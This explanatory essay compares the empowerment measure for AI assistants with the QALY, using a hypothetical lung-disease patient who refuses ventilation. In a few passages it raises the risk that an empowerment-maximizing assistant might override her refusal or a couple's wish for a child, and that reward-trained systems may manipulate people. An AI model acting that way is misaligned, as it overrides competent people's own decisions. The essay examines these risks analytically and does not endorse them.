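# Length of life and quality of life in empowerment measures and in health economics

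## What do empowerment and the quality-adjusted life year measure?

Empowerment and the quality-adjusted life year (QALY) both assign a number to a person's future. Empowerment comes from research on artificial life and measures how much a person can influence what happens next. Some researchers propose it as the goal of AI assistants. The QALY comes from health economics and combines how long a person lives with how healthy they are during that time. The two measures can give different results for someone who is very ill.

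A hypothetical 78-year-old woman has advanced lung disease. Her doctors offer long-term ventilation, in which a machine pushes air into her lungs through a tube in her neck. With the ventilator, she would live another 24 months in lasting distress and could bring about 4 distinguishable outcomes each month. Without it, she would go home with comfort care, live another 4 months, and could bring about 16 such outcomes each month. She refuses the ventilator.

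These numbers are invented to make the comparison definite enough to calculate. In practice, nobody counts a patient's outcomes per month, and no doctor could guarantee a figure of exactly 24.

Ventilation here is a life-prolonging treatment, meaning that its purpose is to postpone death, whether or not it cures anything or makes the patient feel better. Dialysis and tube feeding often have the same purpose. The treatment burden is the pain, dependence, days in hospital and side effects that the patient endures for the extra time. Comfort care aims to relieve symptoms such as breathlessness, not to lengthen life.

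A competent adult may refuse treatment even when the refusal shortens her life. The High Court in England applied this rule in *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002). Ms B, who was paralysed from the neck down, asked her hospital to switch off her ventilator, and her doctors refused. The court found that she had the mental capacity to make the decision and that the hospital was treating her unlawfully. Competence is a modest requirement. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, a person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. An unwise decision does not by itself prove that she lacks these abilities.

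### Empowerment

Empowerment was first applied to animals and simulated creatures, and only later to assistants. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for one quantity that any creature could use to tell good situations from bad ones, so that a designer would not have to write a new scoring rule for every task. Their companion paper of the same year, *Empowerment*, lists specific scores this quantity would have to replace, such as the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the money in a person's bank account. Each of these gives its holder more options. Sugar keeps the bacterium alive for longer, so it can reach more places, rank gives the chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and money lets a person do more things. Their advice is "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

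Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) use the example of a corkscrew to make the same point in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field. Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no particular bottle in mind, so being prepared seems to have some value before anyone knows what the preparation is for.

Empowerment counts the outcomes an agent can tell apart rather than its actions, because many actions can lead to the same result. If an agent can do a hundred different things but always perceives the same outcome, it has, as Klyubin and colleagues put it, no control over the world whatsoever. If it can reliably bring about either of two outcomes that it can tell apart, it has one bit of empowerment, the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely options. Each further independent yes-or-no choice doubles the number of outcomes and adds one bit, so 4 outcomes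 make 2 bits and 16 make 4.

Suppose the woman on the ventilator can decide whether the television is on and whether her daughter comes in. These two choices give four combinations, or 2 bits of empowerment. At home she can also decide whether to eat at the table and whether to sit outside, which gives sixteen combinations, or 4 bits. The exact definition treats her actions as messages sent over a noisy channel to her own later perceptions, so a choice that takes effect only some of the time adds less than one bit.

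Under this definition, a patient's empowerment depends on what she could do, whether or not she does it. A woman who could sit outside but never wants to has the same empowerment as one who goes out every afternoon.

Empowerment also depends on how finely someone divides up the outcomes. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The same page ends up visible, but the reader feels and sees different things while turning it. Klyubin and colleagues go by what the agent itself perceives, which is reasonable for a simulated creature with one simple sensor but settles much less for a human being, who perceives an enormous number of trivial differences. If every television channel counts as a separate outcome, the woman on the ventilator has dozens of outcomes instead of 4. Anyone who wanted to use empowerment in a real hospital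 would first have to decide which differences count, and that decision could change how two treatments rank. The example takes the counts of 4 and 16 as given.

Finally, empowerment does not measure how good or bad the outcomes are. Klyubin and colleagues count this as the main advantage of using information theory, since the measure does not depend on the task or on the "meaning" of actions and states. An agent that can choose between two futures has one bit of empowerment, whether both are pleasant or both are dreadful. The woman's distress lowers her empowerment only to the extent that it stops her from doing things. Her death lowers it to zero, because she can no longer affect anything.

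### Why anyone would want an assistant to maximize it

The usual way for an assistant to help a person is to watch what they do, infer their goal and help with that, but people's goals are hard to infer. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the risk with a robot that operates a set of doors. If the person wants to go through door C and the robot guesses B, it opens B and doesn't help. A robot that tries to raise the person's empowerment opens both B and C, without being told the goal. It leaves A closed because the person can't fit through it, and D closed because it leads to the same place as C.

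The idea was tested in a simulated grid, where heavy blocks boxed in a simulated person and an assistant could move the blocks. In the harder version, the person stood in the middle with a block on each side. An assistant that tried to infer the person's goal succeeded in all 100 trials when it had only two candidate goals and one of them was the true goal. Its success rate fell to 55% when neither candidate was the true goal, and to 50% when it had to treat every free space as a possible goal. When it failed, it typically put a block on top of the true goal, and the person walked up to the block and waited. The waiting gave the assistant no new information, so both stayed there until time ran out. The assistant that maximized empowerment succeeded every time but was slower. The person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with about 2.6 when the other assistant chose between two goals that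 included the true one.

Later work avoids guessing what a person wants, and does so in more realistic settings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes how to train assistants to increase the influence of a person's actions on future outcomes, without modeling that person's reward function (the rule that scores outcomes for a learning algorithm). Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a language model that helps programmers. They reasoned that a programmer typing routine code exercises very little choice, because anyone could predict the next line. So they trained the assistant to write the predictable code and stop where the code becomes hard to predict, which is where the programmer's own decisions begin. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78%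 of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often, although it made 38% fewer of them.

Another argument for leaving goals out concerns safety more than convenience. Ellis and colleagues point out that human values may be hard to write down as a reward function and may change over time, and that a system trained to satisfy them may learn to manipulate people. On this view, an assistant that widens a person's options has less incentive to manipulate what the person wants.

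These are decent arguments, and the experiments support them for blocks and code. They are weaker for the woman with lung disease, because they assume the assistant doesn't know the person's goal, and she has said what she wants. Du and colleagues themselves found that inferring the goal works better when there are few possible goals and the assistant has the right list. She has only two possible treatments and has named the one she will accept.

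Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, favour the approach but object that the 2005 measure lacks a clear connection to people's ability to attain goals, which they consider a key part of power. Their replacement counts the goals a person could attain, with more credit for those she could attain reliably. It still takes no account of which goals she actually has. If each of the example patient's outcomes counts as one possible goal that she can attain for certain, both measures give 2 bits for 4 outcomes and 4 bits for 16.

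### The quality-adjusted life year

The QALY has a more practical origin. A health service with a fixed budget needs a common unit to compare a drug that adds months of life with an operation that removes pain. One QALY is one year of life in full health, or two years at half of full health.

In a 2026 briefing, the UK Parliament's science office, POST, calculates QALYs for an invented patient called Helen. She is 55, has trouble walking, needs help with washing and dressing, is in persistent pain and often feels anxious. Her health has a quality weight of 0.61, so three years in that state come to 1.83 QALYs. A new treatment raises the weight to 0.97 and gives her five years instead of three, for a total of 4.85 QALYs. The gain of 3.02 QALYs includes both the improvement in her quality of life and the two extra years.

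The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which recommends what England's National Health Service should pay for, then asks what each additional QALY costs. Its threshold, which the government decided to raise, is now £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY gained. For a gain the size of Helen's, that would justify spending roughly £75,000 to £106,000 more than existing care costs. POST cites a 2026 review of 19 high-income countries in which 15 used QALYs in their decisions, but only England, Ireland and the Netherlands had a formal cost-per-QALY threshold.

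The woman's case depends on the weights. A weight of 1 stands for full health, and a weight of 0 stands for a state as bad as being dead, so a year in it adds nothing to the total. Some states are worse than dead and have weights below 0, so every additional month in one of them makes the total smaller. The patient, or someone like her, fills in a questionnaire, but the weight comes from applying a formula based on surveys of the general public to the answers.

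NICE's *Glossary* mentions only a scale from 0 to 1 in its short definition, but the weights that POST describes go below 0. This difference hardly matters for most treatments, but it matters a great deal for the woman on the ventilator. With negative weights, extra months of life can count against the treatment that provides them, whereas on a scale that stops at 0 they can at worst add no value.

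The questionnaire's five headings also show how far the QALY and empowerment overlap: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The first three are mostly about what a person can do, and an empowerment measure would register much of the same loss. The last two are about how the person feels. So the woman's dependence on a machine lowers her score on both measures, while her distress in itself lowers only her QALY score.

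Health economists have not settled how much weight length of life should get relative to quality. According to POST, from 2009 to 2022 NICE gave extra weight to health gains from life-extending treatments for patients with a short time to live. It then replaced that rule with one that gives extra weight to gains in either length or quality of life for the most severely ill. Some American analysts use an "equal value life year", which gives every added year of life the same value whatever the patient's health. They adopted it in response to the complaint that QALYs disadvantage disabled people.

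The two measures also differ in purpose. The QALY helps a committee decide which treatments to offer to a population. It is not meant to tell an individual patient which of them to accept, and she would keep the right to refuse long-term ventilation even if it scored well. Empowerment, in the proposals above, would be the goal of a system that deals directly with the person.

### What follows for her refusal

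Ventilation would give the woman half as many bits per month for six times as many months. Whether it scores higher on empowerment depends on how the months are combined, but if they are simply added, ventilation gives three times the total. The QALY comparison depends largely on the weight of a month on the ventilator. If that weight is below 0, four months at home yield more QALYs than twenty-four on the ventilator, provided that months at home have a weight above 0. If it is somewhat above 0, the longer life could still yield more QALYs.

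An assistant whose goal is empowerment would also have to respond to her answer. Heitzig and Potham suggest, without formal analysis, that their system would give a person the means of self-harm only if it predicted that the person would most probably not use them, because self-harm would reduce the person's later power. Refusing a ventilator is not self-harm in law or in ordinary speech, but a score made up of present and future options does not obviously distinguish the two. It is therefore unclear whether such an assistant would accept her refusal or try to change her mind.

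## Why does empowerment favour survival and ignore suffering?

Empowerment ranks the ventilator above comfort care because of its mathematical form, which comes from the theory of communication. A telephone line has a capacity: the most information that a sender can get through it per second, however she encodes her messages. Empowerment is the same quantity for the channel that runs from a person's actions to what she later perceives:

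E = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

A is the action, S is the later state, and p(a) is the probability of each action. I(A; S) is the mutual information between them, the average number of bits that an observer of the state learns about the action. To calculate it, take each combination of an action and a state, divide the probability of the state after that action by its overall probability, and take the logarithm to base 2. The mutual information is the average of these logarithms, weighted by how often each combination occurs:

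I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)]

Suppose the woman on the ventilator has a call bell and rings it on half of occasions. If the nurse comes whenever she rings and never otherwise, each outcome has a probability of 1 after the matching action and 0.5 overall. The ratio is 2, its logarithm is 1, and the bell gives her one bit. Now suppose the nurse misses one ring in ten and also comes on one in ten of the occasions when the woman doesn't ring. The usual outcome has a ratio of 0.9 to 0.5, with a logarithm of 0.85, and the unusual one has a ratio of 0.1 to 0.5, with a logarithm of −2.32. The weighted average is 0.53 bits. If the nurse comes half of the time whatever the woman does, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the bell gives her no empowerment.

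The result also depends on how often she rings. If she never does, nobody can learn anything about her actions from the nurse's visits. The definition therefore takes the maximum information that any mix of actions would carry, whatever she usually does.

Mutual information is the uncertainty about the state minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the action. When each action has only one possible result, knowing the action leaves no uncertainty, so mutual information equals the uncertainty about the state. It is largest, at log₂ k, when the person makes all k reachable states equally likely. As Heitzig and Potham note, log₂ k is also an upper limit, so noise can only lower the figure. The woman's 2 bits on the ventilator and 4 bits at home are log₂ 4 and log₂ 16.

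### What follows from the formula

Everything in the formula is a probability, and the states enter it only as labels. Swapping the labels changes neither the probabilities nor the result. If the woman fights for breath in all four of the situations she can bring about on the ventilator, and another patient can bring about the same four in perfect comfort, both have 2 bits of empowerment.

Pain does affect the count if she can switch it on and off. If she has a pump that relieves her pain whenever she presses a button, each of her four situations comes in two versions, one with pain and one without, which gives her eight outcomes and 3 bits. A drug that ended the pain for good would score lower than the pump, with four outcomes and 2 bits, unless it also let her do more. A button that caused pain in an otherwise comfortable patient would also add one bit.

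Empowerment is also never negative, however bad a state is, so it has no counterpart to the QALY's negative weights. Knowing what someone did cannot, on average, make the result harder to predict. At worst it makes no difference, and the mutual information is zero.

A dead person's empowerment is exactly 0. *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) explains this using terminal states, which an agent cannot leave. Any action there leads back to the same state, so actions have no effect on what comes next. Since 0 is the lowest possible score, no state ranks below death, and any state in which a person can still influence something ranks above it.

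Empowerment gives weight to control, not to life itself. A patient in an irreversible coma scores 0, the same as a dead one. But death ends all control permanently, so a measure of future control will nearly always favour survival. Christov-Moore and colleagues, who include Polani, one of the inventors of empowerment, regard this as a strength. They want artificial agents that look after themselves and others, and they argue that an agent with more control over its surroundings is better able to avoid terminal states. They define an agent's health as its likelihood of avoiding those states over some period. By this definition, the woman would be healthier over six months on the ventilator than at home, regardless of how she felt.

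### The example patient over time

Simply adding up the months gives 24 × 2 = 48 bit-months with ventilation and 4 × 4 = 16 with comfort care.

If her choices in one month don't restrict her choices in the next, the total in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different histories she could bring about. On the ventilator that number is 4²⁴ = 2⁴⁸, or about 281 trillion, so the total is 48 bits. At home it is 16⁴ = 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so the total is 16 bits.

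Ventilation scores higher than staying at home as long as it leaves her more than 16 ÷ 24 = 0.67 bits a month, which is less than one dependable yes-or-no choice. If she could control only the television, she would still have 24 bit-months on the ventilator, compared with 16 at home.

Making her life at home richer raises its total slowly, because each extra bit requires twice as many outcomes. To reach 48 bit-months in four months, she would need 12 bits a month, or 4,096 outcomes instead of 16. The logarithm causes part of the gap between ventilation and home. If the outcomes themselves were added up, ventilation would win by only 96 to 64.

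Another method is to look at a single later date, such as the sixth month. On the ventilator she can still bring about 4 outcomes, so she has 2 bits. If she went home, she has been dead for two months, so she has 0. The comparison is 2 against 0 for any date after the fourth month and before the end of the twenty-fourth, whatever her four months at home were like. A date within the first four months would favour home, by 4 bits to 2. Christov-Moore and colleagues point out that the choice of horizon affects behaviour in this way. An animal gives up control while it sleeps to survive longer, and a person may spend savings, which are a form of stored control, on a medical procedure.

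The zero depends on counting only what she can perceive herself. If the outcomes are states of the world at large, her actions can still matter after her death. She might write letters to her grandchildren, or leave her house to one daughter rather than another. Someone who looked at the world in the sixth month could tell which she had done, so her actions during the four months at home would carry some information past her death. This doesn't obviously favour comfort care, since she could also write a will on the ventilator, but it does show that a dead person's lack of empowerment doesn't imply that her earlier actions have no effect after her death.

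### Does suffering reduce control?

A defender of empowerment can reply that the measure already includes suffering indirectly. People in severe pain find it hard to concentrate, exhausted people do less, and delirious people cannot reliably carry out a plan. If suffering takes away control, it lowers empowerment, and the measure doesn't need a separate term for it.

Christov-Moore and colleagues describe several ways this could happen in a simulated agent. Its eyesight could depend on its energy, its strength could decline with wear, fatigue could temporarily disturb its behaviour, and something like a toxin could distort its picture of the world. These are suggestions for programmers rather than measurements of patients, but each has an obvious counterpart in serious illness and would make the channel from action to outcome noisier or narrower.

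For the woman on the ventilator, the reply could change the result. Suppose delirium took away all her control in 16 of the 24 months and left her 2 bits in each of the other 8. Her total would fall to 16 bit-months, the same as with comfort care. Noise could have the same effect. If she got the outcome she intended only about 71% of the time, and otherwise got one of the other three at random, she would have 0.67 bits a month, which again totals about 16 bit-months.

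That isn't an extreme level of impairment. But the calculation assumes that she has no such trouble at home, where advanced lung disease is also tiring. If her choices failed at the same rate at home, her 4 bits a month would fall to about 2. Comfort care would then total 8 bit-months, compared with 16 for ventilation. Illness has to reduce her control much more on the ventilator than at home before it changes the ranking. The example already includes some of that difference, because she starts with 4 outcomes on the ventilator and 16 at home, and that part shouldn't be counted twice.

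The reply makes almost no difference under the single-date method, because any control she still has in the sixth month, however noisy or narrow, is more than zero.

A measure that penalizes helplessness more heavily shows the limits of the reply even better. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of their 2026 work, allows a person's power to be negative. Its measure squares the probability of attaining each possible goal, adds up the squares and takes the logarithm. If a patient's four outcomes happen at random whatever she does, each has a probability of ¼, the squares add up to ¼, and her power is −2 bits. If the same outcome always happens whatever she does, her power is 0. So a delirious patient in surroundings that change unpredictably could score below zero, which sounds like a state worse than dead.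 Yet a clear-headed patient in constant agony who can reliably bring about four outcomes would score +2, because the measure penalizes lack of control rather than suffering. The 2026 version removes negative scores by always counting the state a person is in as one attained goal.

Both versions also let the assistant's model of a person's rationality vary with her condition. An assistant would then have a reason to keep her thinking clearly, and therefore to treat pain that clouds her judgement and to avoid painkillers that make her drowsy. This benefits her when pain relief also makes her more alert, but when relief makes her less alert, empowerment counts the lost alertness in full and the relief only if it lets her do something more.

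That leaves suffering that doesn't interfere with anything. Christov-Moore and colleagues' account of unpleasant feeling also ties feeling to survival. In their account, a feeling is good or bad depending on whether the agent's predicted chances of staying out of terminal states are rising or falling. This fits pain from a hot stove, which prompts a person to move her hand, but it fits the woman's distress on the ventilator badly. She still feels the distress, even though in the example her survival for 24 months is secure and she can do nothing in response.

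### Does more empowerment mean a better life?

The best mathematical reason to think that empowerment serves people's interests is a theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. Its subject is a variant called effective empowerment. The original definition asks how much information a person's actions could carry. The variant asks how much they do carry, given how she and the assistant actually behave, and adds this up over time with less weight on later steps. The theorem relates the total, E, to the reward J that the person obtains on average across all the goals she might have:

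√E ≤ (β / e) × J

The number e is about 2.718, and β describes how consistently she picks the actions that bring her more reward. Rearranging the formula shows that her average reward is at least (e / β) × √E. If an assistant quadruples her effective empowerment, this guaranteed minimum doubles. The result holds when the assistant looks far enough ahead.

The proof starts from the fact that the person chooses her actions with some reward in mind. If her actions strongly influence the distant future, they must carry a lot of information about that reward, which means she is not acting at random. A person of limited rationality departs from random behaviour only to the extent that some options are better for her than others, so the proof can use the size of the departure to derive a lower bound on the reward.

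Some experiments also suggest this. In the computer game Overcooked, a simulated cook prepares dishes while an assistant passes ingredients. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 points when the assistant maximized effective empowerment, 69 when it acted at random and 39 when it tried to infer the cook's reward. The pair finished more dishes when the cook had more influence. But the simulation doesn't include death or anything like pain.

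The theorem assumes that the person's possible rewards are uniformly distributed. This means that before the assistant learns anything about her, every way of assigning reward to the states of the world is equally likely, so no state is more likely to be desirable than any other. That may be reasonable for the squares of a grid, since a person could want to go to any of them, but it isn't reasonable for states that involve pain. Almost everyone wants to avoid fighting for breath, and an assistant can know this without studying a particular patient.

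Suppose the tube in the woman's neck begins to hurt equally whatever she does. The differences between her options stay the same, so she makes the same choices with the same effects, and her effective empowerment doesn't change. But her reward falls by the full amount of the pain. The theorem leaves little room for such a fall because the paper's definitions keep average reward between 0 and 1, so no life can be rated below zero.

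According to the paper's appendix, the argument needs a correction term for other distributions of reward. In the woman's case, that term would have to reflect how rarely people want to be in pain. Adding it would probably be sensible, but somebody would then have to tell the assistant which states are bad, and the appeal of empowerment was that it made this unnecessary.

Permanent death conflicts with a second assumption, that a person with unlimited time could reach every state of the world, because a patient who dies reaches no further states. A simulation that restarts at random after each episode satisfies this assumption automatically. The proof also relies on the distant future settling into a stable pattern that doesn't depend on where the patient began. If death is permanent, the only such pattern is that she is dead.

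*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also names a conflict between empowerment and what people want as perhaps its main safety risk. In its example, a couple who have a child can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that counted their options might try to stop them from having the child, even though nobody wants it to. The woman who refuses the ventilator also prefers a future with fewer options.

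### How should a long-term measure count death?

The 2026 metric of Heitzig and Potham is the most fully developed proposal for adding up power over a lifetime. It has four layers. Every possible goal g is a set of states in which the goal counts as attained, and C is the person's capability to attain it. C is 1 if she is already in such a state. If she isn't, it is a discount factor γ times the C she can expect at the next step, or 0 if there is no next step. So C is roughly the probability that she will attain the goal, with a deduction for delay. The other layers are:

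I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, summed over all possible goals

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over all people

L = −log₂ E[(Σ δⁿ 2^(−ηPₙ))^ρ], where the inner sum runs over all steps n from now on

I is one person's power, P is the power of everyone together at one moment, and L is their long-term power, which the assistant tries to raise. E is the average over possible futures, and δ discounts later steps. The designers use the four exponents to encourage what they want. A larger ζ favours goals that a person can attain reliably, ξ protects the people with the least power, η evens out power over time, and ρ discourages uncertainty.

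With one person, certain outcomes, all exponents set to 1 and no discounting, most of this disappears:

L = −log₂ Σ 2^(−I)

Heitzig and Potham require ζ to be above 1 and the discount factors to be below 1. The settings used here lie just outside that range, but they make the arithmetic easier to follow, and the value of ζ has no effect anyway when every goal is either certain or impossible.

Each step now adds a penalty of 2^(−I) to the sum, and a smaller sum means more long-term power. A step at 2 bits adds ¼, a step at 4 bits adds 1/16, and a step at 0 bits adds 1. A dead person has 0 bits if exactly one possible goal matches the state of being dead.

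Suppose a person has 2 bits of empowerment while she is alive, and the calculation covers three steps. The penalty is ¼ for each step she is alive and 1 for each step she is dead. If she lives for two steps, the total is ¼ + ¼ + 1 = 1.5. If she lives for only one, it is ¼ + 1 + 1 = 2.25, so the longer life has the lower penalty. If the calculation instead counts death once and then stops, the longer life still totals 1.5, but the shorter one totals ¼ + 1 = 1.25 and has the lower penalty.

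Heitzig and Potham use both methods in the same paper. Their step-by-step formula for long-term power counts a final state once and adds nothing afterwards. In their example of a robot with a "destroy" button, the destroyed state repeats at every later step, so the loss of the robot's help keeps adding to the total. The example is about destroying a robot, not a person dying, but anyone who applied the metric to a patient would have to choose one of the two methods.

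For the woman with lung disease, the result depends on this choice. The table covers 25 months so that she is dead for at least one month in both futures. Lower totals are better.

| Future | Penalty if death persists | Penalty if death counts once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits: two steps alive | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 bits: one step alive | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| Example patient: ventilation | 7 | 7 |
| Example patient: comfort care | 21.25 | 1.25 |

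The second method favours comfort care only because every month of life adds a penalty, whoever the patient is, and not because she wishes to avoid a long and distressing treatment. For a healthy woman with 10 bits a month, each month of life adds about 0.001, so she too would get the best score by dying at once. The reason is one of the metric's axioms, which says that adding a final state in which everyone has unlimited power must not change the score. Unlimited power has a penalty of zero, so leaving out the months after death has the same effect as treating the dead woman as all-powerful.

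The first method is the more sensible one, and it favours ventilation even more strongly than the simple sum of bits did. In the simple sum, comfort care could match ventilation if she had 4,096 outcomes a month at home. Here it can't, because the 21 months after her death add a penalty of 21, while the total for ventilation is 7. Even unlimited power during her four months at home would only reduce the penalty for those months from 0.25 to 0.

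Heitzig and Potham list a plain discounted sum of power as one way to combine steps. With that formula, a month at 0 bits adds nothing, so it makes no difference whether death is counted every month or only once. They rejected it because they wanted the assistant to avoid large swings in people's power over time. The formula they chose heavily penalises the loss of a person's last few choices, which helps protect anyone an AI system might otherwise leave helpless. For the woman with lung disease, each month after her death counts against comfort care four times as much as a month on the ventilator counts against ventilation.

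## How does the quality-adjusted life year trade length of life against quality?

In QALYs, the months after the woman's death count as zero, so they add no penalty to comfort care. The comparison depends on the quality weight of a month on the ventilator. In Britain and many other countries, these weights come from interviews in which members of the public choose between imaginary lives.

### The time trade-off

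Hall, de Freitas and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating utilities/disutilities for high-risk metastatic hormone-sensitive prostate cancer*, interviewed 200 members of the British public about life with advanced prostate cancer. Some of the authors worked for the drug company Janssen. Each person read a description of a state of health and imagined living in it for 10 years and then dying. The interviewer offered a shorter life in full health instead, and moved the number of years up and down until the person found the two lives equally good. The weight follows by division:

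weight = years in full health ÷ years in the state

Someone who finds 6 healthy years as good as 10 years in the state gives it a weight of 0.6.

People gave an average weight of 0.71 to hormone treatment alone and 0.64 to hormone treatment with the chemotherapy drug docetaxel. Severe nausea and vomiting lowered the second weight by another 0.21, and hair loss by 0.04. QALY calculations include the burden of treatment through reductions like these.

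Suppose the chemotherapy lasts half a year and does not affect quality of life afterwards. Without severe side effects, the patient loses 0.07 × 0.5 = 0.035 QALYs, and about 18 extra days of life at a weight of 0.71 would make up for that. If he vomits throughout, he loses 0.14 QALYs and needs about ten extra weeks at the same weight.

People disagreed a lot. The standard deviation for the chemotherapy state was 0.27, so answers of 0.4 and 0.9 were both quite ordinary.

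### Weights below zero

Some people would rather die at once than spend 10 years in a particular state. No number of healthy years, however small, is then low enough to match it. For these cases Hall and colleagues put 10 healthy years in front of both options. One life now consists of 10 healthy years followed by 10 years in the state, and the other consists of up to 20 healthy years and nothing else. A person who settles for fewer than 10 healthy years is giving up good years to avoid the bad ones, so the weight is negative:

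weight = (healthy years accepted − 10) ÷ 10

An answer of nine years gives a value of −0.1, and four years gives −0.6. The lowest possible answer, zero years, gives −1, so the interview can't record a lower value even for a worse state. Researchers call the added healthy years "lead time". The composite time trade-off uses the ordinary question for states better than dead and the lead-time question for the rest.

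For the woman with lung disease, a ventilator weight of 0.2 would mean 10 years on the machine are worth 2 healthy ones to her. A weight of −0.1 would mean she'd give up one healthy year to avoid them. A person could easily hesitate between those weights, especially if she has never lived on a ventilator, but the first counts in favor of using it and the second counts against.

### The standard gamble

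The standard gamble uses risk instead of time. The person chooses between staying in the health state for certain and taking an imaginary treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills her at once. The weight is the value of p at which she has no preference between the two. If the lowest chance of success she would accept is 60%, the state has a weight of 0.6.

For a state worse than dead, the certain option is death, and the gamble offers a chance p of full health and a chance 1 − p of living in the state. At the point where she can't decide, the gamble is worth zero:

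p × 1 + (1 − p) × weight = 0, so weight = −p ÷ (1 − p)

If life on the ventilator has a weight of −0.1 for the woman, she would need at least a 1 in 11 chance of full health to risk living that way rather than die.

The standard gamble usually produces higher weights than the time trade-off, because many people are reluctant to risk immediate death even when they strongly dislike the health state. Its weights therefore partly reflect attitudes to risk. Britain's national weights come from time trade-offs.

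### From a questionnaire to a weight

Interviewing people about every illness would take too long, so health economists use a general questionnaire, the EQ-5D. Its current version, the EQ-5D-5L, has five headings, each with five levels of severity, from no problems to extreme problems or being unable to do something. The answers form a five-digit profile. There are 3,125 possible profiles, from 11111 for full health to 55555 for the worst state.

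A value set converts the profile into a weight. *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026), from ISPOR, a professional society for health economists, explains that the weight starts at 1 and falls by an amount for each problem, depending on its heading and level. In *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026) derived the current UK amounts from 1,200 composite time trade-off interviews. The interviews covered 102 states, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate values for the other 3,023. For 55555, the subtractions total 1.567, which leaves a weight of −0.567, so a year in that state cancels out more than half a year in full health.

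The previous British value set, from interviews in the early 1990s, had only three levels and is simple enough to work through by hand. Take someone who is confined to bed, can't wash or dress herself and can't do any of her usual activities, but has no pain and isn't anxious or depressed. Her profile is 33311:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Start at full health | 1.000 |
| Any problem at all | −0.081 |
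| Confined to bed | −0.314 |
| Unable to wash or dress | −0.214 |
| Unable to do usual activities | −0.094 |
| At least one problem at the worst level | −0.269 |
| Weight | 0.028 |

A year of this life counted for about as much as ten days in full health, although the person reported no pain or anxiety on the questionnaire. Moderate pain and moderate anxiety would lower the weight by another 0.123 and 0.071, to −0.166. Biz, Alava and Wailoo (2026) point out in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* that the 0.269 deduction applied to 211 of the 243 possible states, and all but one of those had a weight below 0.5.

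The new value set has no such extra deduction, but the choice of value set still affects the scores of very ill people. In *EQ-5D population norms for England*, Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026) scored the same survey answers with the current British value set and an earlier one for England. NICE had declined to use the earlier set because of doubts about its data and modelling. The average scores were almost identical across the whole population. Among the 159 people who described their own health as very bad, the average was 0.243 with the British set and 0.313 with the English one, mainly because the British set subtracts more for severe pain.

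### The woman's two treatments in QALYs

Suppose the woman's four months at home have a weight of 0.6. Comfort care then gives her 4/12 × 0.6 = 0.2 QALYs. Ventilation gives her two years, so its total in QALYs is twice the weight of life on the ventilator. If that weight is −0.1, the total is −0.2 QALYs, and comfort care gives more. If it is 0.2, the total is 0.4 QALYs, and ventilation gives more, although she refuses it. The break-even weight is 0.1, because she'd live six times as long on the ventilator, and each month would have to be at least one-sixth as good as a month at home.

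That threshold is low. If a month on the ventilator were weighted at the average for people in very bad health in Cheng and colleagues' survey, ventilation would give her 0.49 QALYs, more than twice as many as comfort care. The survey covered only private households, so it probably missed many people as ill as she is. Still, a distressing treatment won't necessarily get a negative weight, even though negative weights are possible.

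A higher QALY total also doesn't mean that a health service should pay. At a weight of 0.2, ventilation gains 0.2 QALYs over comfort care. NICE's threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY would support extra spending of £5,000 to £7,000 for that gain. NICE can multiply gains by 1.2 or 1.7 when a condition is especially severe, but even the larger multiplier only raises the range to £8,500 to £11,900, and two years of ventilation would almost certainly cost more. At a weight of −0.1, ventilation yields fewer QALYs than comfort care, and multiplying that loss can't turn it into a gain.

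QALYs are used to divide a budget, so the weight for ventilation would be an average over everyone who might receive it. A patient whose own weight was −0.1 could decline the treatment even if the average were 0.2. If her view of four months at home corresponds to a weight of 0.6, her refusal is consistent with a weight below 0.1 for the ventilator. Her doctors must respect her refusal even if she doesn't express her view as a number.

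### Do people trade a constant share of their time?

Multiplying a weight by a number of years assumes that a person would give up the same share of her remaining life for full health, however long she has left. Someone who would give up 4 of 10 years would then also give up 8 of 20 years, or 4 of her last 10 months. The assumption matters here because the standard interview uses a span of 10 years, and the woman has at most two years left.

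Group averages sometimes come close to trading a constant share of remaining life, but individuals often depart from it. People with little time left may refuse to trade at all. In 1981 McNeil and colleagues asked healthy volunteers how much life they would give up to avoid losing their voice through surgery for throat cancer. Hardly any would give up time when they were considering survival of five years or less. This reluctance pushes the quality weights for short periods towards 1, which favours ventilation because it offers more months.

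Very bad states can have the opposite effect. In 1982 Sutherland and colleagues described a "maximal endurable time", the longest people thought they could put up with a bad state before they would prefer death to more of it. Suppose the woman could bear six months on the ventilator at a weight of 0.5, and each later month had a weight of −0.2. The full 24 months would give her 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.05 QALYs, compared with 0.2 at home. Six months of ventilation followed by withdrawal would give her 0.25, more than either. A single weight for "life on a ventilator" can't produce that result, because it gives every month the same value.

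Stalmeier and colleagues found that some people preferred a shorter time in a bad state to a longer one, yet judged the longer one equal to more years in good health. These people seem to have applied a fixed proportion as a rule of thumb, without considering whether they wanted the extra years. If many respondents do this, time trade-off interviews will make constant proportions look more common than they are and will miss some of the people for whom extra time is a burden.

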